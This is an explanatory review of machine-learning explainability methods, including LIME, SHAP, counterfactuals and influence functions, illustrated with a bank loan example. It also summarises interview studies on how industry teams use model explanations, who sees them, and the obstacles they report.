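# How teams that deploy machine learning explain their models, and the obstacles they report

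## What explanation methods do and who asks for them

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a machine-learning model behaves as it does. Many writers call this interpretability, though some official bodies distinguish the two. A machine-learning model is a program that a computer has fitted to past cases to make predictions about new ones. Companies use these models to price insurance, detect fraud and assess borrowers. The staff who run a model, the officials who check it and the customers it affects often want reasons for its output. Computer scientists have developed many techniques to supply them, and several of the best known date from 2016 and 2017.

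For example, a bank might use a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history in a model that estimates the probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). In *Machine learning explainability in finance*, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019) applied explanation methods to a model of this kind for mortgages. The model's data covered 6 million UK mortgages, according to Jung and Bracke (2019) on the Bank of England's staff blog.

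### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

The bank could use a model that is interpretable by design, meaning simple enough to read directly. One example is a short decision tree, which might predict high risk if debt exceeds half of income and the applicant missed a payment last year. Another is a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature (an input such as income), so an analyst can plot the effect of income alone.

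The bank could instead train a more complicated model, such as a neural network or a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Nobody can follow all those trees at once, so analysts compute a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that they produce after training.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should avoid this second route when a decision can seriously harm someone. In her account, a post-hoc explanation is a simpler model that approximates the original. If it matched the original perfectly, the bank could use it instead, so it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads the reader in the other 10% of cases, with no sign of which cases those are. Even when the outputs agree, the explanation can be wrong about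 how the model produced them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she describes, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model never uses race. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, the usual term for how closely an explanation reflects what the model computes.

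Rudin disputes the common defence of complicated models, that they predict better. She calls this a myth for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, and recalls a project on New York's electrical grid in which algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Credit data partly support her. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, compared models on home-equity credit lines. Their neural network classified 74.75% of cases correctly, against 70% to 72% for simple rules. A large lender might well pay for even that small improvement.

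In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, prefer readable models where they are feasible. But they accept that large language models have no known readable equivalent, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, for example why a particular applicant scored 0.70, while a global explanation covers the whole model, for example what drives predicted default in general. In *Managing explanations*, a paper on financial regulation, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) associate global explanations mainly with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with customers.

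Analysts can build a global explanation by combining local ones. Jung and Bracke averaged the drivers of thousands of individual predictions and found that the age of the mortgage mattered most. But averages can hide differences between groups. In related work, Bracke and colleagues found that explanations varied significantly between groups of loans, and they used clustering to describe the groups separately.

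### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model near a single case. To explain an applicant's predicted risk of 0.70, the software generates thousands of altered versions of the application, runs each through the bank's model, and gives the most weight to those closest to the real application. It then fits a simple linear model, with only a few features, to the results. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation, and they show how much each feature, such as income or debt, contributes to the prediction.

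LIME fits a simple model g by minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the altered applications z, where f is the bank's model and π(z) is a weight that shrinks with distance from the real case. The simple model has to match the bank's model only near that case, and a feature that matters for this applicant may matter little across the whole loan book. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the bank's model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear summary.

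A demonstration in the paper that introduced LIME shows why engineers adopted the method. A text classifier separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on data held back from training. LIME revealed a problem that the accuracy figure did not, which was that the classifier relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting". In the training data, 99% of the messages containing that word were in the atheism class.

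### SHAP and a worked Shapley calculation

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also gives each feature a number. Methods that do this are called feature-attribution methods. SHAP's numbers are based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here, the players are the features, and the gain is the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

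Suppose the bank's model uses only income and debt, and the average predicted risk is 0.30. The expected prediction is 0.40 when only this applicant's income is known, 0.45 when only the debt is known, and 0.70 when both are known. The Shapley rule divides the rise from 0.30 to 0.70 between the two features. Each feature's share depends on which one is added first, so the rule averages the shares over both orders.

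| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25 | 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.225 |

Income's share is therefore ½[(0.40 − 0.30) + (0.70 − 0.45)] = 0.175, and debt's is 0.225, which add up to the full 0.40. Alone, income would raise the risk by 0.10 and debt by 0.15, a total of 0.25. The remaining 0.15 comes from the combination of this income with this debt, and the rule splits it equally between them.

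For M features the same idea reads φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]. The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that add up feature contributions, only this division meets three conditions:

- the contributions, added to the average, equal the prediction;
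- a missing feature gets zero;
- a feature's share never falls when the model changes in a way that keeps or increases that feature's contribution.

Exact calculation is slow because there are so many sets. Two features give four sets, counting the empty one, while twenty give about a million and thirty give over a billion. For each set, the software must estimate an average prediction over many possible applicants. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the exact problem as NP-hard, which means nobody knows a general algorithm that stays fast as the number of features grows.

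Practical tools approximate each feature's share. Kernel SHAP tries a sample of the feature sets and estimates the shares by weighted linear regression, much as LIME does, while Tree SHAP is a version for models built from decision trees. A common shortcut is to treat features as independent. Because income and debt are related, the software may then score combinations that no real applicant has. Such choices are one reason two methods can disagree about the same applicant.

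### Counterfactual explanations and influence functions

An applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation what income would have secured the loan, but not from a Shapley share of 0.175 for income. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved the same person at £45,000. Software finds such an explanation by searching for the altered application c that is closest to the real application x but receives a different decision: minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x).

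Somebody has to choose the distance d, which determines whether £15,000 more income counts as a smaller change than £5,000 less debt. The nearest alternative may also involve something the applicant cannot change, so Wachter and colleagues often favour offering several different counterfactuals. Davis and colleagues built knowledge of credit into the search as constraints and produced suggestions for 99% of the people in their test data, but this figure does not measure whether real applicants could act on the suggestions.

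Influence functions trace a prediction back to training examples, which for the bank are past borrowers. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask how the prediction would change if one borrower had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without each borrower in turn would answer this, but far too slowly. They instead calculate how the model's parameters would shift if that borrower counted very slightly more, and how that shift would change the error on the current applicant. The estimate is −∇L(applicant)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(borrower), where ∇L is the gradient of the error and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. Scaling this result estimates the effect of removing the borrower.

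*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives an example a positive score if removing it would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score if removing it would raise that confidence.

The method assumes a smooth error surface with a single lowest point, which neural networks violate. Koh and Liang found that their estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and they report useful estimates for a neural network too. Computing and inverting H exactly is infeasible for a model with millions of parameters, so they also approximated that step.

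### Who asks, and what they ask

During development, mostly researchers, data scientists and domain experts want explanations. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how managers and engineers from outside machine learning also need them at deployment, when they have to troubleshoot the system and justify its outputs to customers. Six kinds of people might ask for explanations at the bank.

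| Person | Question | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Why does the model do badly on these applications, and which features could we drop? | Feature attribution on the errors; influence functions |
| Domain expert, such as a credit analyst | Does the model rely on the signs an experienced analyst would use? | Feature attribution, local or averaged |
| Auditor, inside the bank or at a regulator | Is the model sound, and how would it behave in a crisis? | Global explanations; stress tests |
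| Executive | How does the new model differ from the old one, and does it meet our stated principles? | A global comparison with a simpler model |
| End user, the loan officer | How far should I rely on this score for this applicant? | A local explanation |
| Affected person, the applicant | Why did the bank refuse me, can I contest it, and what could I change? | A counterfactual explanation |

The auditor's question about a crisis is probably the hardest to answer. Jung and Bracke give the example of a 10% interest rate, well outside the range in their chart. A linear model's prediction at that rate can be found by extending its line, but the only way to learn how a complex model behaves there is to test it.

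The loan officer and the applicant need separate names because studies often conflate them. The officer uses the model's scores to handle many cases and may be able to override the model, while the applicant sees only the one decision that affects them. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) give "an end user applying for a loan" as an example in their technical specification on explainability. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2020) refers in its abstract to end users "affected by the model", but later defines the end user as the person who consumes the model's output or makes a decision based on it. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) distinguishes decision-makers from impacted groups. If a bank counts its loan officers as the end users, it may show explanations to end users but none to applicants.

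The two groups may need explanations of different quality. ISO/IEC allow an explanation for someone like the applicant to put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is hard to reconcile with Rudin's objection, especially if the applicant wants to contest the decision, because a simplified explanation may leave out the disputed factor.

Not everyone fits a single row of the table. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which stakeholder groups were not always distinct. A person's questions can also change with the task. In an example from *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, a doctor wants an overview of a risk model when first learning to use it, and later, when treating a patient, wants the reasoning about that patient. The same work draws on a bank of more than 50 user questions, which its researchers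 compiled from interviews with 20 designers who reported what users ask, not from users themselves.

### How researchers study the people who use explanations

The natural starting point is to interview practitioners, the people who build, check, ship or maintain models, and follow up whatever seems important. Bhatt and colleagues held sessions of thirty minutes to two hours and asked which explanations an organisation used, for whom, and how it decided. Researchers can learn about reasons this way, and about obstacles they had not thought to ask about. They cannot establish how common an obstacle is, because participants are usually few and rarely a random sample. Most of the organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they were probably more interested in the subject than the average firm. Participants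 also forget things, and employers limit what they may disclose.

Everyone who fills in a questionnaire answers the same questions, so researchers can count the answers, but they can't ask a respondent what an odd answer meant. The reliability of the counts also depends on the sample. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 15 of them (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from just under 30% to about 60%. The sample was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

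Both designs depend on what people say about themselves. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused. A questionnaire would not reliably detect these errors, because the respondents do not know they are making them.

In a contextual inquiry, researchers watch people do a realistic task, such as checking a model with an explanation tool, and question them as they work. The method is slow, so studies include few participants. The researchers often choose the data and the task, so participants work without the deadlines and colleagues that shape their real work. Some participants will also take more care than usual because someone is watching.

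To learn whether an explanation changes what people do, researchers need a controlled experiment in which some participants get the explanation, others do not, and everything else stays the same. If participants are assigned at random, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the explanation caused it. Applying the result to a workplace is harder. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME, non-experts who used it could pick which of two classifiers would generalise better, but that task is very different from approving a bank's model. Researchers can make experiments more realistic by using real material. *Increasing trust and fairness in machine learning applications within the mortgage industry* reports a controlled experiment on actual mortgage applications, with a fraud-detection model from a large financial institution based in the Netherlands, though the result comes from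 one firm and one model.

User studies remain uncommon in machine-learning research. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that about 11% included a user study of any kind. They suspect that researchers are put off by how expensive and slow these studies are. Conferences on human-computer interaction, which they did not count, publish more of them.

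## Interviews across industries: how teams share the work of understanding a model

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies in fields that included banking, healthcare, manufacturing, transport and social media. At these companies, people with different jobs have to understand a model before anyone relies on it, whereas much of the research on explanation methods deals with one person studying one model.

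The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the researchers prepared questions but let the conversation follow whatever the participant raised. They lasted 52 minutes on average. Hong and colleagues first recruited people they knew in industry, then asked them to suggest others. Seventeen participants described themselves as data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The rest were two software engineers who built interpretability infrastructure, two product managers and a user-experience researcher. Hong and Bertini labelled transcript passages by theme, Hullman made a separate pass, and the three agreed on a common scheme.

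### Builders, breakers and consumers

The scheme has three roles. Model builders, mostly data scientists and data engineers, design, train and test the model and connect it to the company's data systems. Model breakers know the subject or the business well enough to notice when the model is wrong, though they may know little about machine learning. They include domain experts (such as physicians and business analysts), product managers who check the model against business goals, and auditors who check that it complies with the law. Model consumers use the output in their own work. Examples include a bank representative who has to explain a loan decision to a customer and an engineer who wants to know whether an expensive machine is about to fail.

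One person can hold several roles. For example, one participant had trained as a physician and worked on models that predict which hospital patients will deteriorate or die.

In the loan example, the credit analyst and the auditor are breakers and the loan officer is a consumer. The applicant has no role. Bank customers come up in the interviews only as people to whom an employee owes an explanation.

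### Work before, during and after model building

Participants described interpretability work that started before there was a model, in a stage Hong and colleagues call ideation and conceptualisation. Builders choose and construct the features during this stage, and a feature that makes no sense to a domain expert will be hard to defend later. A principal data scientist at a financial company started by asking business staff to describe, in their own words, what drove the outcome he had to predict, then went through the data dictionary with them variable by variable. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors wrote a "model white paper" together, explaining what each feature meant and why using it would not break the law. A data engineer at a major bank said that designing features with the compliance team made it easier to win that team's trust during model validation.

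During building and validation, participants examined individual cases, ranked features by importance and compared candidate models. They often wrote the test cases with domain experts, and they looked for edge cases where the model might behave oddly. The head of a consulting firm found that the most important features were usually banal. He expected to learn something from about the fifth or sixth feature in the ranking, which might be both new to the client and something the client could change. The physician's team held feedback meetings about every three weeks throughout the work.

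After deployment, consumers begin to ask for reasons. The head of AI at a bank described two such situations. When the bank refuses a business loan, its representative has to justify the refusal to the customer. Representatives also want to grant more loans, so they look for explanations that would help them turn a refusal into an approval. Counterfactual explanations would help them do this, but could also help them get bad loans approved.

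### What participants wanted to achieve

Hong and colleagues group the reasons for this work under three goals, one of which is to validate and improve the model. Overall accuracy was not enough for the physician, because an accurate model can still miss a critically ill patient. Debugging therefore also meant looking for what the physician called "catastrophic misclassification", and deciding which errors count as catastrophic takes medical knowledge. This goal also includes legal compliance, which a very large proportion of participants gave as a main reason for needing interpretability.

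Teams also use explanations to make decisions and discover things. A scientist in manufacturing had built a model that detects abnormal behaviour in oil pumps. Stopping a pump costs money, and a manager will want to know why an operator stopped it. If the model shows which factor led to the alarm, the operator can answer the manager and perhaps prevent the next failure. A data scientist at a social media company had built a model that predicts which users come back. The main purpose was to learn what brings them back, and accuracy mattered less.

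Teams also had to choose explanations for decisions carefully. A senior data scientist in healthcare reported that a list of the ten most important features "just doesn't help at all". Features that matter to the model can be things a doctor cannot treat. Doctors had told the team that they always look at five particular things, and the prediction had to come with those. It took several discussions to settle on the right set.

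The remaining goal is trust. Almost every participant said they needed confidence in their own models, but many said that persuading others often came first. If colleagues doubted the model or the team behind it, the project could stall.

### Interpretability as a negotiation

The main claim Hong and colleagues draw from these accounts is that people in companies negotiate interpretability with each other. Researchers usually treat it as a property of a model, or as the fit between a model and one person's understanding of it. In companies, coworkers compare what each of them expects the model to do, find where it does something else, and decide whether the model or the person is wrong. They have to repeat this when the model or its use changes, and the result depends on who takes part.

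The physician, for example, had hesitated to show explanations to people in healthcare, for fear that they would read the explanations as causal. If a model predicts death partly from a fast heart rate, a reader might conclude that slowing the heart would save the patient. The physician became willing to show explanations after learning that the clinicians who would use them already knew that a symptom is a consequence of the disease. The same explanation might well mislead a reader without medical training.

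"Negotiation" may suggest more equality than the interviews support. When a model and a person disagreed, the builder often judged which was right. The consultant called his clients' false beliefs about their business "superstition". The physician's ideal was to know when the model was right and then persuade people to follow it. These builders listened to others but made the final decision about what counted as an error.

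### Shape constraints: writing expectations into the model

One participant's team had found a more formal way to handle end users' expectations. Many of these expectations are that raising a certain input should never lower the model's output. A builder can impose such a rule during training as a shape constraint, and then guarantee to users that it holds.

Wang and Gupta (2020) explain the most common type of shape constraint, a monotonicity constraint, in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*. Suppose a bank wants a guarantee that more debt never lowers an applicant's predicted risk. Let z be the debt and x everything else about the applicant. The model f must satisfy f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0. The guarantee applies only when everything else stays the same, so an applicant whose debt and income both rise may still get a lower predicted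 risk. Because the constraint fixes only the direction of the effect, an applicant who wants to know how much the debt mattered needs a different kind of explanation.

Without a constraint, a model can break even obvious rules. Wang and Gupta trained a neural network on 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grades and an admission test score. For students with a test score of 15, the network predicted a higher chance of passing with a grade average of 2.7 than with 3.5. Wang and Gupta suggest that the network may have overfitted where there were few students. Constraining both inputs did not reduce accuracy in a generalised additive model, which classified 94.97% of the test cases correctly with the constraints and 94.89% without them.

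Monotonicity constraints, which let a prediction move in only one direction as a given feature increases, can make credit models worse at ranking borrowers by risk. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) compared constrained and unconstrained versions of gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, on five public datasets. The software enforces a constraint by rejecting splits that would break it and by limiting the values a tree can output. Koklev measured the loss in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The relative loss ranged from about zero to 2.9%. It was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and reached 2% to 3% on smaller ones with many constrained features. A large lender can therefore probably use these constraints with little loss in AUC.

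The builder still has to find out what people expect. For *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians about which features should push a prediction in one direction only. The models predicted ten-year survival after prostate cancer treatment, using data on 85,432 patients. Two unconstrained models had predicted that survival would improve as the cancer stage rose over part of the range. Vallon and colleagues added the clinicians' answers as constraints and found no loss of performance.

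A constraint can also help test an expectation. If adding the constraint makes the model much less accurate, the expectation may be one of the consultant's superstitions. But Wang and Gupta point out that accuracy can also fall because the data are biased, and then the expectation may be more reliable than the data. The participant who described shape constraints to Hong and colleagues wanted better tools for working out why a model was not monotonic when it seemed it should be.

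### Trust that gives builders more freedom

The principal data scientist at the financial company had spent nearly a decade modelling customers at several large firms. Internal audit, legal, compliance and fair-lending staff all oversaw his work, and he gave them plots and other information they could use to explain the models to their own superiors. This gradually earned their trust, he said, and his team then faced fewer restrictions on the types of model it could use and didn't have to monitor them as closely.

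This may be a good arrangement, since auditors who understand a team's methods can reasonably spend less effort checking them. But the account comes from the data scientist who benefited, and Hong and colleagues interviewed none of the auditors. The data scientist also had doubts about the available explanation methods, and the interviews do not establish whether the auditors shared those doubts or knew of them.

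Another participant, a design manager at a software company, worried that when enough colleagues say an AI system works, people tend to agree and build on it, producing "layered assumptions on top of assumptions". He thought this was how companies end up with models that supposedly understand how people feel. A few participants also implied that simply having an explanation could reassure colleagues, because it suggested due diligence. An auditor reassured in this way has learned little about the model, but to the builder this looks the same as reassurance based on understanding.

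### Whether the claim holds beyond builders

Hong and colleagues invited people who had experience with interpretability problems or who needed to communicate their models' results to others. A group chosen partly for that need will naturally describe interpretability as communication, so the sample favours that view. Most participants were builders, and the evidence about what breakers and consumers wanted comes largely from the builders' reports. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hear from every role. They considered observing people at work but chose interviews to reach more industries.

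*The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of jobs. The researchers, all at the engineering company Siemens, held 36 interviews, mainly about manufacturing. They spoke to data scientists, managers, sales staff, safety engineers, certification engineers, service technicians and one domain expert. The interviewees clearly agreed that data scientists depend on domain experts, and that without access to them it can take months to build up the necessary knowledge. Explanations helped the two groups work together when the explanations used concepts the expert already knew. An engineer who thinks in frequencies, for instance, may get little from an explanation in terms of raw sensor readings.

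This supports Hong and colleagues, with two reservations. One hypothesis guiding the interviews was that explanations support communication with domain experts, so the researchers were already looking for that answer. Also, a single domain expert cannot confirm what domain experts in general need.

Safety engineers generally did not know about explanation methods. Interviewees disagreed about whether a certifier needs to understand a model. Some thought it enough to test the model on hidden data, while others expected certifiers to demand that developers understand their models in depth. If a certifier only runs tests, there is little to negotiate about the model's reasoning.

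*Trust in Data Science* (2020), which draws on observation of a company's data-science team, reports that most business staff wanted to know why a model made particular decisions, but the data scientists often could not tell them. The data scientists stressed the results and played down the need to understand the model, and real-world tests took the place of explanations. As Hong and colleagues would predict, the data scientists and business staff were negotiating trust, but they did so largely without interpretability.

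More recent work still describes understanding a model as a group task. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, uses two case studies to describe how companies can organise predictive maintenance, the use of models to forecast when machines will need repair. He describes specialists interpreting the output together and then adjusting their workflows, but does not measure how common such arrangements are. Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers were the main audience for explanations, so many explanations may never reach anyone outside the technical team.

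### Obstacles in the methods and between colleagues

Many participants had tried LIME and SHAP and were generally uneasy about them. The principal data scientist found LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the features he used and with the random seed, the number that determines which randomly altered versions of a case LIME tries. SHAP gave him consistent results, but he would not call that good enough, since SHAP's figures are still estimates and can be consistently wrong.

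Builders also knew of no common method or set of tools for comparing models. They constantly compared models that differed in features, settings, training data or version, and many called this essential. Two models can have the same accuracy and still refuse different applicants, so a bank that replaces one with the other needs to know which decisions would change. One healthcare team generally kept the data the same and varied only the model, so that any difference in results had to come from the model.

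Model builders often found it hard to tell what their colleagues did not know, a problem two participants called the "curse of knowledge". Even when they could tell, they struggled to explain it, and charts did not always help. Meetings were hard to schedule, and no participant mentioned a tool that let domain experts comment in their own time. The problem persists in finance, where an interviewee in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) had to build a "translation layer" by hand, sorting the patterns in charts into linear, inverse or complex relationships so that the business unit could understand them.

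Tools also caused practical problems. Many came from universities, where researchers seldom have reason to write dependable software. Others could not handle the size of a company's data or did not fit its existing systems. Three years later, Decker and colleagues heard similar complaints about computing cost, and also heard that too few people could interpret the results.

### Failures whose cause lies outside the model

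Some failures are unrelated to what the model learned. A lead data scientist at a software company described asking a colleague to check a model's parameters before integration and being told to use the same ones as last time. When something then went wrong, the hard part was working out whether the model or the surrounding system had caused it, and "getting the right people to fix it". Six other participants said an investigation could lead them beyond the model. Checking an error against two years of past data could take the data engineer at the bank several days.

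Most explanation methods are of limited use here, because they start from the inputs that the model received. Suppose a faulty update makes a bank's system record monthly income as if it were annual. The model would then receive a twelfth of each applicant's real income and rate them as risky. SHAP would correctly attribute the high risk to low income. That might give an alert engineer a clue, but it wouldn't show that the income figures were wrong.

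Finding such causes is still a leading complaint in the literature on monitoring, the practice of checking a system while it is in use. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 academic sources and 57 others, such as tool websites and preprints. Of the 19 challenges they identified, the most frequently reported was isolating the root cause of a problem across the parts of a system, which appeared in 31 sources. Organisational and skill gaps appeared in 30.

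Few of the reviewed approaches help directly. Software now handles most detection and alerting, but people still do much of the diagnosis by reading logs and inspecting subgroups of cases. This is partly because monitoring tools cover only some of a system. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model's predictions, any steps taken by AI agents, the computing infrastructure, and the application that uses the output. None of the 94 sources covered all five, and only eight covered four.

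These figures count sources, and a vendor's website counts as much as an interview study. About two-thirds of the mentions of challenges came from papers and websites that present a monitoring method or tool. Their writers have some reason to emphasise the problems they hope to solve.

Practitioners who answered for themselves put other things first. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people in 11 countries. About a third of them answered an open question about the challenges of monitoring. The answers fell into four themes, and root causes were not among them:

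| Theme | Share |
|---|---|
| Extra work and cost of monitoring | 40% |
| Setup and configuration | 31% |
| Integration with existing systems | 21% |
| Data quality and availability | 8% |

When participants chose improvements from a list of eight, explanations of problems and their root causes received 7% of the choices, the smallest share.

The survey does not show that diagnosis has become easy. Recommended fixes received 12% of the choices and automatic repair 10%, and software usually has to identify a cause before it can do either. Two-thirds of the participants worked in teams of ten or fewer, where it may be simpler to find the right person to ask. For many of them, getting a monitoring system to run at all was probably the more immediate problem. Even so, 40% said that identifying and resolving a problem took between three days and more than a week, a figure that includes both finding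 the cause and repairing it.

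## Interviews about deployed explanations: which methods run and who sees them

While Hong and colleagues asked how people in a company come to understand a model, Bhatt and colleagues asked which explanation methods organisations run and who sees the results. They focused on local explanations, which they considered the kind most relevant to people outside the technical team. But in practice these explanations went mainly to engineers, who used them to check models before release.

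### Two sets of interviews

Fiddler Labs, a company that sells software for explaining and monitoring models, led about twenty hour-long interviews with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The interviewers asked what made models hard to deploy and whether explainability would help. Most of the data scientists struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and one wondered whether 5 features might work as well as the 60 in use. One organisation could measure how far each feature had drifted since training, but wanted to know whether the drifting features were the ones that mattered to the model. Others needed reasons to give customers, and those in finance had to get every model through an internal audit.

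The other interviews, about deployment, covered roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI. About half of the organisations were companies, and the rest were academic or non-profit bodies, including civil-society groups and think tanks. About a third of the interviewees were executives, about half were research scientists or engineers, and the remainder were professors who described their consulting work for industry. Therefore, probably well under thirty of them worked with a deployed explanation method every day.

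Several of the researchers worked for companies that sold explanation tools: Ankur Taly for Fiddler, Joydeep Ghosh for CognitiveScale and Ruchir Puri for IBM. People may be inclined to say yes when a vendor asks whether its kind of product would help, so the needs reported in Fiddler's interviews may be somewhat overstated. The finding about who sees explanations is easier to believe because it doesn't make the products look good.

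### Who saw the explanations

Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of deployed explanations. They selected these examples, so the table does not show how common each use was.

| Field | Model's task | Method | Who saw the explanation | How the organisation judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers | Completeness |
| Insurance | Risk assessment | Feature attribution | Risk analysts | Completeness |
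| Content moderation | Malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators | Completeness |
| Finance | Cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers | Sensitivity |
| Facial recognition | Smile detection | Feature attribution | Engineers | Faithfulness |
| Content moderation | Sentiment analysis | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers | Size of change |
| Healthcare | Medicare access | Counterfactual explanation | Engineers | Size of change |
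| Content moderation | Object detection | Adversarial perturbation | Quality-assurance engineers | Size of change |

Engineers are the audience in five of the table's eight cases, which is less than the "almost exclusively ML engineers" that Bhatt and colleagues describe in their conference slides. Loan officers and content moderators are end users because they act on a model's output, but the table includes none of the people affected by that output, such as the borrower or the person who wrote the review. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, found a similar gap at news organisations, which built dashboards for staff more often than explanations for readers.

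The last column of the table shows that the organisations knew little about whether their explanations worked. None of the criteria measured whether the reader understood the explanation or made a better decision with it. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Shapley values have this property by design, so they will score well on a test of completeness even if a loan officer can't make sense of them. Sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. According to the slides, nobody agreed on how to evaluate feature attributions, and SHAP was popular "only due to convenience".

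No interviewee reported deploying a global explanation method, although some had studied such methods in research.

### Shapley values in credit risk

Bhatt and colleagues refer to the organisations by letter. Organisation A helps financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. An institution's data scientists first train a model to the accuracy they want. Risk analysts then stress-test it, and decision-makers such as loan officers review its outputs and decide whether to override them. Organisation A then computes approximate Shapley values, which the risk analysts use before launch to check that the model relies on the features a person would use for the same task.

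Organisation A preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations often clashed with human intuition. The complaint may be fair, since random sampling makes LIME unstable. But if a model has learned something odd, an accurate explanation should look odd too, and analysts who choose the method with the most familiar-looking results may not notice the problem.

Decision-makers at Organisation A could see the Shapley values. The organisation hoped to show them to borrowers eventually. Borrowers did not see them yet, but customer-support staff could use them when telling a customer what had gone into a decision. The values were given as percentages, and Bhatt and colleagues offer the example "55% of the decision was decided by your age".

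### What the percentages leave out

To turn Shapley values into percentages, an analyst divides the absolute value of each feature's contribution by the sum of the absolute values: pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ|φⱼ|. The analyst notes separately whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction.

In the earlier loan example, income contributed 0.175 and debt 0.225 to the rise from an average risk of 0.30 to this applicant's 0.70. Dividing each contribution by the total rise of 0.40 gives 44% and 56%. Support staff might then tell the applicant that income accounted for 44% of the decision and debt for 56%.

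But these percentages divide up the 0.40 gap between this applicant and the average. The decision also depends on the average itself and on the risk level at which the bank refuses a loan, and the percentages include neither. Suppose another applicant has a predicted risk of 0.34, with contributions of 0.0175 and 0.0225. The percentages are again 44% and 56%, although this applicant is barely riskier than average and might well get the loan.

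Percentages can also mislead when features have opposite effects. If income raises the risk by 0.30 and debt lowers it by 0.10, the percentages are 75% and 25%. An applicant who overlooks the sign will think that both counted against the application.

The bank also has to choose the baseline. *The Explanation Game* (2019) reports that methods based on Shapley values can give very different attributions for the same input, even when computed exactly, because the methods compare the input with different reference cases. Suppose the bank compares the original applicant only with approved borrowers, whose average predicted risk is 0.20. The expected prediction is then 0.25 when only the applicant's income is known and 0.45 when only the debt is known. With the same applicant and model as before, income's contribution becomes ½[(0.25 − 0.20) + (0.70 − 0.45)] = 0.15 and debt's becomes 0.35, or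 30% and 70%.

People may cope well with a baseline if somebody tells them what it is. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes a test in which 34 online participants were told that a cough and a fever together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80. When asked to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms, they found an equal split, which SHAP also gives, the most intuitive. A customer who hears only "44%" doesn't know the starting point or the end point, as these participants did.

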